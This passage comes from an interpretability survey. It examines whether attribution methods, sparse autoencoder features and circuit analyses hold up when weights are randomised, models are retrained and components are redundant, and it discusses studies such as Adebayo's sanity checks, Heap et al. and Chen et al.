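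The scores can be right despite the high correlation. If the baseline is black, replacing a black pixel changes nothing in either network, so zero is the right score in both. It is a mistake, though, to conclude that the network recognised a bird because the scores show the outline of one.

Architecture can also produce an outline. Adebayo and colleagues analysed a network that slides one 3 × 3 filter over the image, applies a ReLU at each position and sums the results. The gradient at a pixel depends only on the filter and on which of the nine surrounding ReLUs are active. In a uniform area, these are all active or all inactive, so the gradient is the same from pixel to pixel. At an edge, the pattern of active ReLUs changes and the gradient changes with it, so a random filter gives a map of the edges.

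### When both maps should look alike

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, object that the images in these tests make trained and random networks likely to produce similar maps. An MNIST image contains only a digit, so a trained network should respond to the digit, and a random network may too. Similar maps would then be weak evidence about the attribution method.

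They describe this as confounding. The task determines both what the trained network learns and which images the experimenter tests it on, so the effect of training has to be measured task by task. Let S(*x*; M) be the map for image *x* and network M, let Mₜ be the network trained on task *t*, and let M′ be the random network. The effect of training on the map is then

Λ(*x*) = Σₜ [S(*x*; Mₜ) − S(*x*; M′)] × Pr(*t* | *x*).

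Yona and Greenfeld designed tasks in which the trained and random networks should respond to different parts of the image. In one, they deleted the bottom half of some digits and trained a network to detect the deletion. In another, they added a rectangle or a circle to some digits and trained one network to name the digit and a second to identify the added shape. They also placed two photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, only one of which determined the label. Guided backpropagation gave visibly different maps for the trained and random networks on all of these tasks, and on the tasks with two objects it highlighted the relevant one.

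This refutes the claim that guided backpropagation never depends on the weights. It doesn't account for the Inception v3 result, where the map stayed the same even though the network lost everything it had learned. The revised test is also easy to pass, since one task with a clear difference is usually enough to make the sum non-zero. Yona and Greenfeld accept that the test may be too weak to separate good methods from poor ones.

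How much attribution maps change when weights are randomised depends on the network as well as the task. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors*, Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues (2023) tested guided backpropagation and integrated gradients on three networks that locate objects in photographs. They scored the changes in the maps by eye, giving higher scores to larger changes. Both methods scored 7 on EfficientDet-D0 and 5 on SSD. On Faster R-CNN, integrated gradients scored 5 and guided backpropagation scored 1.

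Guided backpropagation changes the gradient only at ReLUs. EfficientDet-D0 has none, so the method gives the plain gradient there. A general verdict on guided backpropagation would therefore leave out an important condition, whether the model has ReLUs. Padmanabhan and colleagues' verdict is also unclear, because they write in their captions that Faster R-CNN fails the test but in their text that every method passes. There is no agreed threshold for how much a map has to change to pass.

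### Noise and the order of randomisation

A low correlation between a method's maps for the trained and random networks is informative only if the method gives consistent maps when the weights stay the same. A method that gave each pixel a new random number on every run would have a correlation of about zero, which is a perfect result on this test.

The cascade from the output downwards raises a different problem, and *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) critiques this version of the test. While the upper layers are random, the lower ones keep their trained weights. Suppose two units below the output layer have values of 10 and 1, and we redraw the output weights that multiply them from a normal distribution centred on zero. The first unit still makes the larger contribution 94% of the time because its value is larger. An attribution that ranks it first before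 and after randomisation is right both times, but the test counts the agreement against the method.

Passing the test shows that the weights affect the map, which is much weaker than showing that the map is faithful. If a map fails, we can't use it to learn what training changed, at least for this network and these images. Its scores may still be exact, as they are for black pixels, and that may be enough for someone who wants to know what this network does with this input.

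### Sparse autoencoders

Internal components need the same check, especially learned features, because researchers have to find these features before they can give them scores. Single neurons often respond to several unrelated concepts. One explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has dimensions by giving each feature its own direction. An internal state *x* with *n* dimensions would then be a sum

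*x* = Σⱼ *a*ⱼ**f**ⱼ,

where the **f**ⱼ are the directions of many more than *n* features, and most of the strengths *a*ⱼ are zero on any given input.

A sparse autoencoder is a small second network that tries to recover these directions. Its encoder computes a strength for each feature, *z* = ReLU(W_enc *x* + b_enc), and its decoder rebuilds the original state as x̂ = W_dec *z* + b_dec. The columns of W_dec are the learned directions. Training minimises

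‖*x* − x̂‖² + λ Σⱼ |*z*ⱼ|,

where the first term rewards accurate reconstruction and the second keeps most strengths at or near zero. Some versions replace the second term with a rule that keeps only the *k* largest strengths. Once training ends, researchers can ablate or patch *z*ⱼ just as they would a neuron.

An attribution to a feature means little until someone knows what the feature represents. Because there are tens of thousands of features, researchers usually have a language model label them. The model reads passages in which a feature is active and writes a description of it. Researchers then test how well the description predicts where the feature is active in other text.

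### Features from untrained transformers

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on randomised versions of them. Each autoencoder had 64 times as many features as the model's internal state had dimensions, with 32 active at a time. A Llama model wrote descriptions of 100 sampled features per autoencoder, then used them to tell correctly highlighted words from wrongly highlighted ones.

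| Version | Weights above the embeddings | Token embeddings | Scores of the descriptions, largest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | Trained | Trained | Well above chance |
| Randomised, embeddings kept | Random, at the trained scale | Trained | Similar to trained |
| Fully randomised | Random, at the trained scale | Random, fixed for each token | Similar to trained |
| Before training | The original starting values | Random, fixed for each token | Similar to trained |
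| Control | Trained | A new random vector at every occurrence | Near chance |

The control kept the trained weights but gave a word a different embedding each time it appeared, and its scores fell to about chance. The randomised models had no trained weights above the embeddings but gave each word a consistent embedding, and they scored well. The scores therefore seem to depend much more on consistent embeddings than on anything learned in the layers above them.

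Part of the reason is that multiplying by a matrix preserves sparse structure. If the embeddings are a sparse combination of directions, *x* = D*z*, then multiplying them by any matrix W gives W*x* = (WD)*z*. The directions change, but the sparse strengths *z* stay the same, so an autoencoder can still recover them. Heap and colleagues also found signs that a random MLP block makes its inputs sparser, but they leave open which effect matters more in a whole transformer.

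In one untrained model, for example, a feature was active on the word "trainers" in separate passages about tennis coaches, medical simulators and running shoes. The feature detects a word regardless of its meaning, and a labelling model can describe it well enough to score highly.

Heap and colleagues measured this by calculating the entropy of each feature's activity across tokens, −Σ *p* log *p*, where *p* is a token's share of the total activity. With base-2 logarithms, a feature that responds to one token has an entropy of 0, and one that responds equally to four tokens has an entropy of 2. Entropy rose through the layers of the trained models, as we would expect if later features are more abstract. In the randomised models it was generally lower and did not rise in the same way. The trained and randomised models' features therefore differed in a way that the average description score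 did not show.

Autoencoders may still find meaningful structure in trained models, and Heap and colleagues don't claim otherwise. They found a wider gap between trained and random versions in their smaller models, and they cite earlier work in which description scores clearly separated trained from random one-layer transformers. Another earlier study found much more meaningful structure in trained chess models than in random ones. Chess may be a harder test to pass by accident because a knight fork, unlike "trainers", doesn't correspond to any single token.

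In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) kept the transformer trained and made parts of the autoencoder random instead. One version fixed the decoder's directions at random values, and another did the same with the encoder's weights. A third, the soft-frozen version, let each decoder direction move but kept its cosine similarity to its random starting point at 0.8 or higher. The main experiments used Gemma 2 2B.

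| Measure | Partly random autoencoders | Fully trained autoencoders |
|---|---|---|
| Share of variance reconstructed | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Description score | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Finding concepts from a few features | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Editing facts through features | 0.73 | 0.72 |

The frozen decoder and encoder are cleaner controls than the soft-frozen version, which is less random than its name suggests. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting direction can have a similarity of up to 0.6 to any direction perpendicular to the starting one. In a space with 2,304 dimensions, almost every useful direction is nearly perpendicular to a random one, so the soft-frozen version can still learn a good deal.

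Korznikov and colleagues also built artificial data from 3,200 known features, some much more common than others. Three of the four types of autoencoder recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, despite reconstructing about 71% of the data's variance. The fourth type, which Heap and colleagues had used, recovered 43%. Good reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that an autoencoder has found the directions the model uses, even when such directions exist.

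### Random networks as a null hypothesis

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people and found apparent brain activity related to the people's emotions. They had tested so many points in the brain that some appeared to respond by chance. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that interpretability needs a similar warning, and proposes random networks as a null hypothesis, the default explanation that a finding has to rule out.

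The researcher first chooses a statistic T that measures how well an explanation fits. She computes it for the trained network, then applies the whole method again to B randomised networks. The p-value is

*p* = (1 + the number of random networks with T at least as high as the trained network's) / (B + 1).

If none of 20 random networks does as well, *p* is 1/21, or 0.048. With 100 random networks, the smallest possible value is 0.0099.

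The paper's experiments use probes, which are simple classifiers trained to read information from a network's internal state. Probes for the sentiment of film reviews did much better than guessing at every layer of BERT, an early language model, but they did not do significantly better at any layer than probes on 100 versions of BERT with random weights. A review's words partly reveal its sentiment, and random layers preserve enough information about the words for a probe to detect it. Probes for grammatical categories beat those on the random networks only at the middle layers.

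Applying the test to attributions requires a careful choice of T. The paper suggests using the correlation between attribution scores and the measured effects of interventions. This correlation is a good measure of faithfulness but a poor test of whether a network has learned something, because exact ablation scores match the measured effects perfectly in every network, trained or random. T is then 1 for every network and *p* is also 1, so the most faithful method possible would fail the test. T has to measure the claim itself, for example that a few heads account for most of the model's preference for the right name.

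The choice of random network matters just as much. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* lists milder alternatives to replacing every weight, such as randomising one block, rotating the internal states at random or using a partly trained copy of the model. Its test on place names kept Pythia-160M's trained embeddings but randomised the layers above them. A probe predicted a place's latitude and longitude with an R² of about 0.45 from the embeddings alone and 0.38 after the random layers. Comparing the trained model with random guessing would have credited the later layers with information already in the embeddings.

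A fully randomised model is usually too weak a baseline for testing a circuit. GPT-2 with random weights has no systematic preference between "Mary" and "John", so there is no behaviour for a circuit to explain. A partly trained copy that already prefers the right name would be a harder comparison, as would a set of randomly chosen heads in the trained model. Comparing against random heads is also closer to the hypothesis tests researchers have developed for circuits.

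## Do attributions survive retraining and small changes to the weights?

Replacing trained weights with random ones destroys what a network has learned. Other changes to the weights can leave the output the same for every input but still change some attribution scores.

A ReLU neuron with value *h* and outgoing weight *v* adds *vh* to the output. If we multiply its incoming weights and bias by a positive number *c*, its value becomes *ch*. Dividing the outgoing weight by *c* cancels this, because (*v*/*c*) × *ch* = *vh*, so the network still computes the same function. For example, if *h* is 2, *v* is 3 and *c* is 10, the neuron's new value is 20 and its new outgoing weight is 0.3, so it still adds 6 to the output.

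| Score | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient of the output with respect to the neuron | 3 | 0.3 |
| Gradient times activation | 6 | 6 |
| Zero ablation | 6 | 6 |
| Ablation with a fixed baseline of 1 | 3 | 5.7 |
| Typical change in output after adding noise with a standard deviation of 1 | 3 | 0.3 |

The gradient measures the effect of changing the neuron's value by one unit, and rescaling changes how large one unit is relative to that value. Fixed noise has the same problem, because a standard deviation of 1 is large next to a value of 2 but small next to a value of 20. Gradient times activation and zero ablation avoid this problem because they depend only on the product *vh*, which stays at 6. Noise also avoids it if the researcher scales the noise to the component's own standard deviation, as Zhang and Nanda did with token embeddings.

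Other rearrangements do affect zero ablation. If we replace the neuron with two identical copies, each with half the outgoing weight, the function is unchanged but each copy scores 3. Paulo and Belrose (2025) also point out in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* that shuffling a layer's neurons along with their weights leaves its function unchanged. The fifth neuron in one network therefore need not correspond to the fifth neuron in a retrained copy, and researchers have to match components before comparing scores.

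Attributions to input features are more robust than attributions to components. Lin, Covert and Lee (2023), in *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions*, show that any method that works by removing features gives the same scores for two models that agree on every possible input. Such a method uses only the models' outputs, so differences in their weights don't affect the scores.

### How far can a small change move the scores?

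We can define the sensitivity of an attribution as the largest change in its scores within a given radius *r*. Let φ(*f*, *x*) be the list of scores for model *f* and input *x*, and let θ be the model's weights. Then

input sensitivity = max ‖φ(*f*, *x*′) − φ(*f*, *x*)‖ over all *x*′ with ‖*x*′ − *x*‖ ≤ *r*,

weight sensitivity = max ‖φ(*f*_θ′, *x*) − φ(*f*_θ, *x*)‖ over all θ′ with ‖θ′ − θ‖ ≤ *r*.

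A weakness of the second definition is that two networks can compute the same function but differ in how sensitive their attributions are to a change in the weights. Adding 0.1 to the neuron's outgoing weight raises the zero-ablation score from 6 to 6.2 in the original network and from 6 to 8 in the rescaled one, which is ten times the increase. Lin and colleagues avoid this problem by using the models' outputs to measure the distance between them.

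For Shapley values, and for methods that remove one feature at a time, they prove two bounds:

‖φ(*f*, *x*) − φ(*f*, *x*′)‖ ≤ 2√*d* × *L* × ‖*x* − *x*′‖,

‖φ(*f*, *x*) − φ(*f*′, *x*)‖ ≤ 2√*d* × max |*f* − *f*′|.

Here *d* is the number of features and *L* is the model's Lipschitz constant, a limit on how steeply its output can change anywhere. The argument for the second bound is short:

1. Suppose the two models' outputs never differ by more than δ.
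2. The output with some features removed is an average over replacement values, so it also differs by at most δ.
3. A feature's contribution is the difference between two such outputs, so it differs by at most 2δ. The same holds for a Shapley value, which is an average of contributions.
4. If each of *d* scores changes by at most 2δ, the length of the whole change is at most 2δ√*d*.

For example, with 100 features and a δ of 0.01, no single score can change by more than 0.02. The first bound follows in the same way, with *L*‖*x* − *x*′‖ in place of δ.

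The method of removal affects both bounds. With fixed baselines or marginal removal, the models' outputs have to be close on every possible input, including unrealistic ones. Conditional removal requires this only on realistic inputs, but it weakens the bound for changed inputs, because changing the known features also changes the distribution of the missing ones. In that bound, *L* becomes *L* + 2*BM*, where *B* limits the size of the model's output and *M* limits how quickly that distribution can change. *M* can be very large when features are strongly correlated.

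The bank's model from earlier uses only income, and all the applicants with high incomes live in the north. Suppose a second model uses only the district. The two models agree on every real applicant but would disagree on a northerner with a low income. For a northerner with a high income, marginal removal attributes 0.5 to income and 0 to district in the first model, and the reverse in the second. Conditional removal attributes 0.25 to each feature in both models.

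The example also shows how loose the bound can be. The models' outputs differ by 1 on the imaginary applicant, so the bound for marginal removal is 2√2, or about 2.83, but the scores change by only 0.71.

Lin and colleagues found the first bound similarly loose when they tested it on a logistic regression with four artificial features. The measured changes never exceeded the bound and were often far below it. When two features were perfectly correlated, the bound for conditional removal was infinite, but the measured changes were modest.

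The input bound suggests that a model with a smaller Lipschitz constant should have steadier attributions. Lin and colleagues trained networks with different amounts of weight decay, a penalty on large weights that tends to lower this constant. More weight decay made Shapley values change less on a wine dataset and three image datasets. This could happen just because the scores were smaller, but rank correlations, which don't depend on the scores' overall size, showed the same trend on the wine data and MNIST. The heaviest weight decay also made one image classifier less accurate.

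These are upper bounds, so they don't imply that scores must change when the model changes a lot. Lin and colleagues found that removal-based scores change when the weights are random, but their theorem doesn't explain why. Similar predictions on ordinary inputs don't guarantee similar scores either. Earlier researchers altered models and inputs so that the attributions changed greatly while the predictions stayed nearly the same. The bounds also cover only input features. They don't extend to internal components, because when we split a neuron into two copies, its scores changed even though the distance between the functions was zero.

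### Equally accurate models

Two models can disagree about which features matter without anyone having tampered with them. Training selects one model from many that would have done about as well. Statisticians call the whole collection a Rashomon set, after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. If *f*\* is the best model and ε is a small margin, the set is

R(ε) = {*f* : loss(*f*) ≤ loss(*f*\*) + ε}.

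Lin and colleagues built a pair of such models to test their second bound. Both were logistic regressions on four features, one with weights of 5, 0, 3 and 1 and the other with weights of 0, 5, 3 and 1. The first two features were identical in the data, so the models made the same predictions on every realistic input. The two models' Shapley values were nearly equal under conditional removal, but could differ greatly under marginal removal or a fixed baseline. When they weakened the correlation between the first two features, the gap between the methods shrank because the models' predictions then differed on real data as well.

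We can extend the example to any split of the 5 between the first two features. If both features equal 1 and the baseline is zero, the first one's contribution to the weighted sum can be anything from 0 to 5. We can't use accuracy to determine which split is right. But the two features' joint contribution is always 5, so an attribution to the pair is robust across all these models even though the individual scores are not.

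These models have different mechanisms. If we change the first feature and hold the second fixed, only one model's output changes. The different scores correctly describe this difference. However, a high score for income in one model doesn't show that any accurate model must rely on income.

Averaging the scores over many models produces a single answer that may not describe any of them. Lin and colleagues note that an average of attributions can equal the attribution of an averaged model. Averaging over all splits of the 5 would give each feature 2.5, which would not help someone whose application went to the model with weights of 5 and 0.

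### What further training changes

Even within a single training run, a circuit found at one checkpoint may not describe the model at a later one. In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) used EAP-IG to find circuits in Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, at checkpoints spread over 300 billion tokens of training.

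Individual heads often changed function during training. In Pythia-160M, one head started copying the right name in the indirect object task after about 4 billion tokens, then abruptly stopped at about 30 billion. Another head recognised an item in a sequence, such as "Thursday", and promoted the next one. It lost this behaviour near the end of training, just as a head in a later layer gained it. A researcher who scored particular heads would therefore get different results at different checkpoints, even though the model's performance on the tasks stayed steady.

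The sequence of steps was more stable than the heads that carried them out. In the indirect object task, some heads detect the repeated name, and others use that information to steer attention away from it. A final group copies the remaining name or suppresses the repeated one. For each step, Tigges and colleagues ablated the heads that perform it and divided the effect by the effect of ablating every component that could have influenced that step. This ratio was generally above 50%, and above 70% for the final group. It did not change dramatically when individual heads changed roles.

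This is good evidence that the familiar steps remained important, but the method is biased towards finding them. Tigges and colleagues worked out the algorithm from the model at the end of training, then looked for heads with those roles at earlier checkpoints. Other ways of computing the answer could appear and disappear without lowering the shares much. The task is also simple, and they caution that harder tasks may allow a greater variety of algorithms.

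A head can play the same role in two models but affect their outputs differently. Some heads suppress words that have already appeared and that the model is about to repeat. When the model has to choose between two names, these heads lower the score of the right name in GPT-2 small, but in the Pythia models they help the model choose it. In Pythia, both names are already strong candidates by the time the signal reaches these heads, and the heads suppress the one that has appeared more often, which is the wrong one. Their attributions therefore have opposite signs in GPT-2 small and Pythia, although the heads follow much the same rule.

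In *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way*, Elimadi (2026) compares two versions of GPT-2 small, each trained from the same starting weights on another billion tokens. The standard version continued with ordinary next-token prediction. The adversarial version was also trained to predict well despite small changes to the token embeddings, chosen to increase its error. After this training, the standard version got 99.6% of the indirect object prompts right and the adversarial version got 99.4%.

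Elimadi ranked each model's connections with EAP-IG and counted how many he had to keep to recover a given share of the full model's logit difference. The logit difference on corrupted prompts counted as zero recovery.

| Share recovered | Connections, standard training | Connections, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 512 | 1,000 |
| 80% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 85% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 90% | 4,000 | 1,000 |
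| 95% | 16,000 | 2,000 |

The standard model has the smaller circuit at a threshold of 70%, but the adversarial model's circuit is much smaller at 90% and above. The other adversarial models that passed his checks also had smaller circuits at high thresholds, and the result held with a second training dataset. Which model appears to solve the task more simply therefore depends on the threshold.

The counts alone don't show that the mechanisms differ. EAP-IG relies on gradients, which may estimate effects more accurately in the adversarial model if adversarial training made its responses smoother. Better estimates would rank the important connections higher and so produce a smaller circuit, even if the mechanism were the same. The models' scores are also close only on this task. On Greater-Than, the adversarial model scored 0.442 and the standard model 0.671.

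### Different features from the same transformer

Attributions to learned features can change even when the transformer stays the same. If researchers retrain its sparse autoencoder from a different random initialization, a feature that received a high score the first time may have no counterpart in the new autoencoder.

To measure how often this happens, Paulo and Belrose trained autoencoders on the same data in the same order, changing only the random seed that set the initial weights. They then paired the features of two autoencoders to maximize the average similarity, once using the encoder's directions and once using the decoder's. They counted a feature as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

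By this measure, two autoencoders with about 32,000 features, trained on one MLP block of Pythia-160M, shared 42% of them. Autoencoders with about 131,000 features, trained on Llama 3 8B, shared 30%. Across nine autoencoders for Pythia, about 35% of the features in any one of them had no match in the other eight. Some of the unmatched features were easy to describe, so a clear description does not guarantee that another run would find the same feature. One of these features responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.865 in an automatic test.

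Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 autoencoders with 16,384 features each on one layer of GPT-2. For each feature, they counted how many of the other 95 autoencoders had a feature with a similar decoder direction, again using a cutoff of 0.7. On average, a feature had a match in about 75% of them. This percentage isn't directly comparable with Paulo and Belrose's, because the measure is more lenient (it ignores the encoder) and the layers and autoencoder sizes differ.

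The type of autoencoder made a large difference. In the table, a feature is stable if it reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs and unstable if it reappeared in at most 5%. JumpReLU autoencoders learn a separate activation threshold for each feature, while TopK autoencoders keep a fixed number of the strongest activations.

| Type | Features active at a time | Share of variance reconstructed | Stable features | Unstable features |
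|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with a sparsity penalty | 62 | 0.833 | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 0.884 | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 48 | 0.882 | 56.0% | 8.0% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 52.2% | 9.8% |

The most reproducible type of autoencoder also reconstructs the least of the model's internal state, so choosing one for stability alone could discard information that an attribution needs. But greater stability doesn't always mean worse reconstruction. JumpReLU reconstructs about as much as the smaller TopK version and has fewer than half as many unstable features. Longer training improves stability only up to a point, and with TopK the share of unstable features levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens.

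Unstable features often responded to word fragments or punctuation, and they were active less than half as often as stable ones. To compensate for this difference in activity, Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many unstable features as stable ones. Removing the unstable features still damaged reconstruction and next-token prediction much less than removing the stable ones. Average attributions over ordinary text may therefore depend little on unstable features, although one could still matter on a prompt containing the text that activates it.

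An unstable feature may also be one of several ways to describe the same structure. Suppose part of the internal state has coordinates (*a*, *b*) = (2, 1), and the rest of the network computes 3*a* + *b*, which is 7. One autoencoder learns the two coordinate directions, so zero ablation gives its features scores of 6 and 1. Another learns a different perpendicular pair, (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, −0.6).

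- The first feature has a strength of 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2. One unit of it adds 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.6 to the output, so its score is 5.2.
- The second feature has a strength of 0.8 × 2 − 0.6 × 1 = 1. One unit of it adds 0.8 × 3 − 0.6 × 1 = 1.8, so its score is 1.8.

The individual scores have changed, but each pair adds up to 7, and removing both features of either pair has the same effect. The transformer's mechanism is identical in the two cases, whereas the bank's two models would give different decisions for an applicant with an unusual combination of income and district.

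Gerasimov and colleagues found evidence of this kind of ambiguity in GPT-2. The unstable features from different runs spanned nearly the same main directions, even though the individual features did not match. They then built artificial data with 80 features that each had their own direction and 20 that lay in a single plane. The 80 reappeared in nearly every run, but those in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time.

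GPT-2's unstable features spread over the equivalent of about 60% of the available dimensions, so knowing the region they share narrows down the explanation much less than it would if they lay in a plane. Gerasimov and colleagues also accept that some unstable features may have another cause. But the share of stable features collapsed on a randomly initialised GPT-2, so their measure distinguished a trained transformer from a random one, which description scores often fail to do.

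### Removing a component and training again

So far, retraining has come before we score a model's components, but it can also be part of the scoring. We can remove a component and test the network with its remaining weights unchanged, or train a new network without the component and test that.

Sara Hooker and colleagues made the second approach well known in 2019 with ROAR, short for "remove and retrain". As in a deletion test, they replaced the pixels that an attribution method ranked highest, but they did this throughout the dataset and then retrained the classifier. The retrained network has therefore learned from altered images, unlike the network in an ordinary deletion test.

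But retraining also lets the network learn to use other inputs as substitutes. If we hide income from the bank's trained model, it gives every applicant the same answer and is wrong about half of them. If we train a new model without income, it can use the district instead and get every decision right. Income accounts for 50 percentage points of accuracy by the first measure and none by the second.

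*Beyond receptive fields* (Tian, August 2026) reported a difference of this kind in convolutional networks that label every position in a DNA sequence. Each network was a stack of blocks, and the later, long-range blocks let its convolutions combine information over greater distances. Each block added its output to a running total, so a block could be removed by skipping that addition. On real human DNA, removing the long-range blocks from a trained network lowered accuracy by 0.2919. Networks trained from scratch without those blocks lost only 0.0181, a sixteenth as much.

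Tian traces the difference to normalisation layers, which rescale a network's internal values. Some of them subtract an average over the entire sequence, so every position receives a little information from every other position, even if the convolutions cover only a few positions. When labels come in long runs, this information can be almost enough to determine the answer. In an artificial task where labels rarely changed, a network whose convolutions covered only 9 positions reached 0.967 accuracy. The best possible accuracy was 0.976 with the whole sequence and at most 0.548 with 9 positions alone.

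To test this explanation, Tian varied the normalisation and kept the rest of the set-up the same, using simulated DNA.

| Normalisation | Summarises the sequence when the network is in use? | Accuracy lost, fixed weights | Accuracy lost, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | 0.4249 | 0.3740 |
| Separate for each position | No | 0.4371 | 0.3741 |
| Batch, with averages fixed after training | No | 0.4662 | 0.3687 |
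| Instance | Yes | 0.4165 | 0.0424 |
| Group | Yes | 0.4099 | 0.0452 |

The loss with fixed weights is similar in every row, but after retraining it falls to about 0.04 only when the remaining normalisation layers can summarise the sequence. This strongly supports the claim that normalisation substitutes for the long-range blocks.

Tian goes further and argues that ablation overstates what the blocks contribute, because removing a block also removes its normalisation layers and part of the route the blocks provide. The table doesn't settle this, because we would see the same pattern of losses if the trained network had relied on the blocks' long-range convolutions and only the retrained network had learned to use the summary instead. Removing the convolutions while keeping the normalisation would help separate the two explanations.

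The losses of 0.2919 and 0.0181 answer different questions in any case. Let θ be the trained weights, let θ₋ be the same weights without the component, and let θ′ be the weights of a network trained without it. The two measures are

loss with fixed weights = accuracy(θ) − accuracy(θ₋),

loss after retraining = accuracy(θ) − accuracy(θ′).

Ablating a component without retraining measures how much this particular network depends on it, while retraining without the component measures how much worse a network of this kind does when it has to learn without it. The ablated network is one possible setting of the smaller architecture's weights, so if training found the most accurate setting, the retrained network's loss could never exceed the ablated network's. Li and Janson's optimal ablation lies between the two approaches, because it adjusts the value that replaces the component but leaves the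 other weights alone.

An engineer deciding whether to include long-range blocks in the next network should use the result from retraining. On Tian's task, she could omit them with little loss of performance, provided that the labels still come in long runs and the normalisation still covers the whole sequence. Someone who wants to know why the existing network labelled a sequence as it did needs the result with fixed weights, because the retrained network learned another way to do the task.

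## What does redundancy do to measured importance?

In Tian's DNA networks, other layers could take over most of the long-range blocks' function after retraining. A trained network can also already contain several components with the same function, so ablating one of them may have no effect.

Suppose the output is 3 max(*a*, *c*), with *a* and *c* both equal to 2. The output is 6, and both baselines are zero.

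| What we do | Result | What it tells us |
|---|---|---|
| Remove one component | 0 for each | The output doesn't depend on this component while the other one works |
| Remove both | 6 for the pair | The two together supply the whole output |
| Start with neither and restore one | 6 for each | Either component is enough on its own |
| Calculate Shapley values | 3 for each | The component added first contributes 6 and the other contributes 0, so each averages 3 |

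All four results are exact. The mistake would be to conclude from the zeros in the first row that neither component does anything.

We can measure the redundancy by subtracting the two single effects from the joint effect, which gives 6 − 0 − 0 = 6. The difference is zero in a linear model such as 3*a* + *b*. In the squared toy model it is negative, 49 − 48 − 13 = −12, because each component makes the other's effect larger.

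### AND, OR and additive arrangements

An OR gate is a logic gate that needs only one of its inputs, and an AND gate needs all of them. In *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) apply these terms to circuits and add the ADDER gate, in which every input makes its own contribution. In their toy transformer, two attention heads write values that sum to *x*. Each head writes 1, except that one head writes 1.5 in the ADDER version.

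| Arrangement | Output | Both heads | One head | Neither | Effect of removing one | Effect of restoring one | Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | ReLU(*x* − 1) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| OR | 1 − ReLU(1 − *x*) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| ADDER | ReLU(*x*) | 2.5 | 1 or 1.5 | 0 | 1 or 1.5 | 1 or 1.5 | 1 and 1.5 |

Removing a head from a clean run detects the AND and ADDER arrangements but misses the OR. Restoring a head into a corrupted run detects the OR and ADDER arrangements but misses the AND. With two components, the Shapley value is the average of these two effects, because each component can be added either first or second. The Shapley value detects all three arrangements but gives the same scores for AND and OR.

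*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes removal as a test of necessity and restoration as a test of sufficiency. In its example, a model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron combines the two words and raises the logit of "Prize". On a prompt of random words, restoring the head alone does nothing, because the neuron still lacks "Peace". Restoring the neuron is enough, because its stored value already reflects both words. Removing components on the "Nobel Peace" prompt would have identified both the head and the neuron.

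Most circuit discovery methods start from a clean run, so they tend to miss redundant components. ACDC, for instance, tests connections one at a time and permanently removes any that have little effect. If the search starts with *a* in the max example, removing *a* changes nothing, so ACDC drops it. Removing *c* then lowers the output by 6, so *c* stays in the circuit. If the search starts with *c* instead, the circuit contains only *a*. Both circuits reproduce the output perfectly but have no components in common, so their Jaccard index is 0.

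EAP misses both heads in the OR arrangement because the output has levelled off at *x* = 2. With enough steps, however, EAP-IG gives each head a score of about 0.5.

Redundancy may therefore explain some of the instability of circuits. Chen and colleagues used different random seeds to generate 30 circuits of 1,000 connections for the indirect object task, then counted the connections on which each pair of circuits differed. With ACDC, pairs differed on about 22 more connections on average when the search used removal alone than when it also used restoration. With Edge Pruning, which learns a mask over the connections, the gap was about 90. With EAP it was only about 5, but we would expect a small gap from a method that misses redundant connections every time.

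Chen and colleagues also used both tests to classify the connections in GPT-2 small. They counted a connection as part of an AND gate if only removal found it, an OR gate if only restoration found it, and an ADDER gate if both did. The OR gates almost always joined heads with the same function, while the AND gates usually joined heads with different functions. This is good evidence that the OR connections are interchangeable. Removing a single OR connection hardly changed the output, but this is less informative because they had defined OR connections as the ones that removal missed. The ADDER gates, which either test can find, contributed most to the output.

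At equal sizes, the circuits from the combined search were about as faithful as those from removal alone, but ablating the combined-search circuits did more damage to the model. A faithfulness test would therefore not have revealed the connections that removal alone missed. *Navigating by Old Maps* (2026) adopts the same combination of tests.

Using both tests can still miss redundancy. Suppose a model needs any two of three heads. Removing one head from a clean run leaves two, which is enough, and restoring one head into a corrupted run gives the model only one, which is too few. Each head scores zero on both tests, although the three heads together supply the whole output.

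### Two rocks and a bottle

Philosophers of causation have long discussed a similar case, which *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) applies to neural networks. Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle, and both rocks hit it at the same moment. The bottle would still have broken if only one of them had thrown. This is called overdetermination. If Suzy's rock instead breaks the bottle before Billy's reaches it, Billy's rock is only a backup, and this is called preemption.

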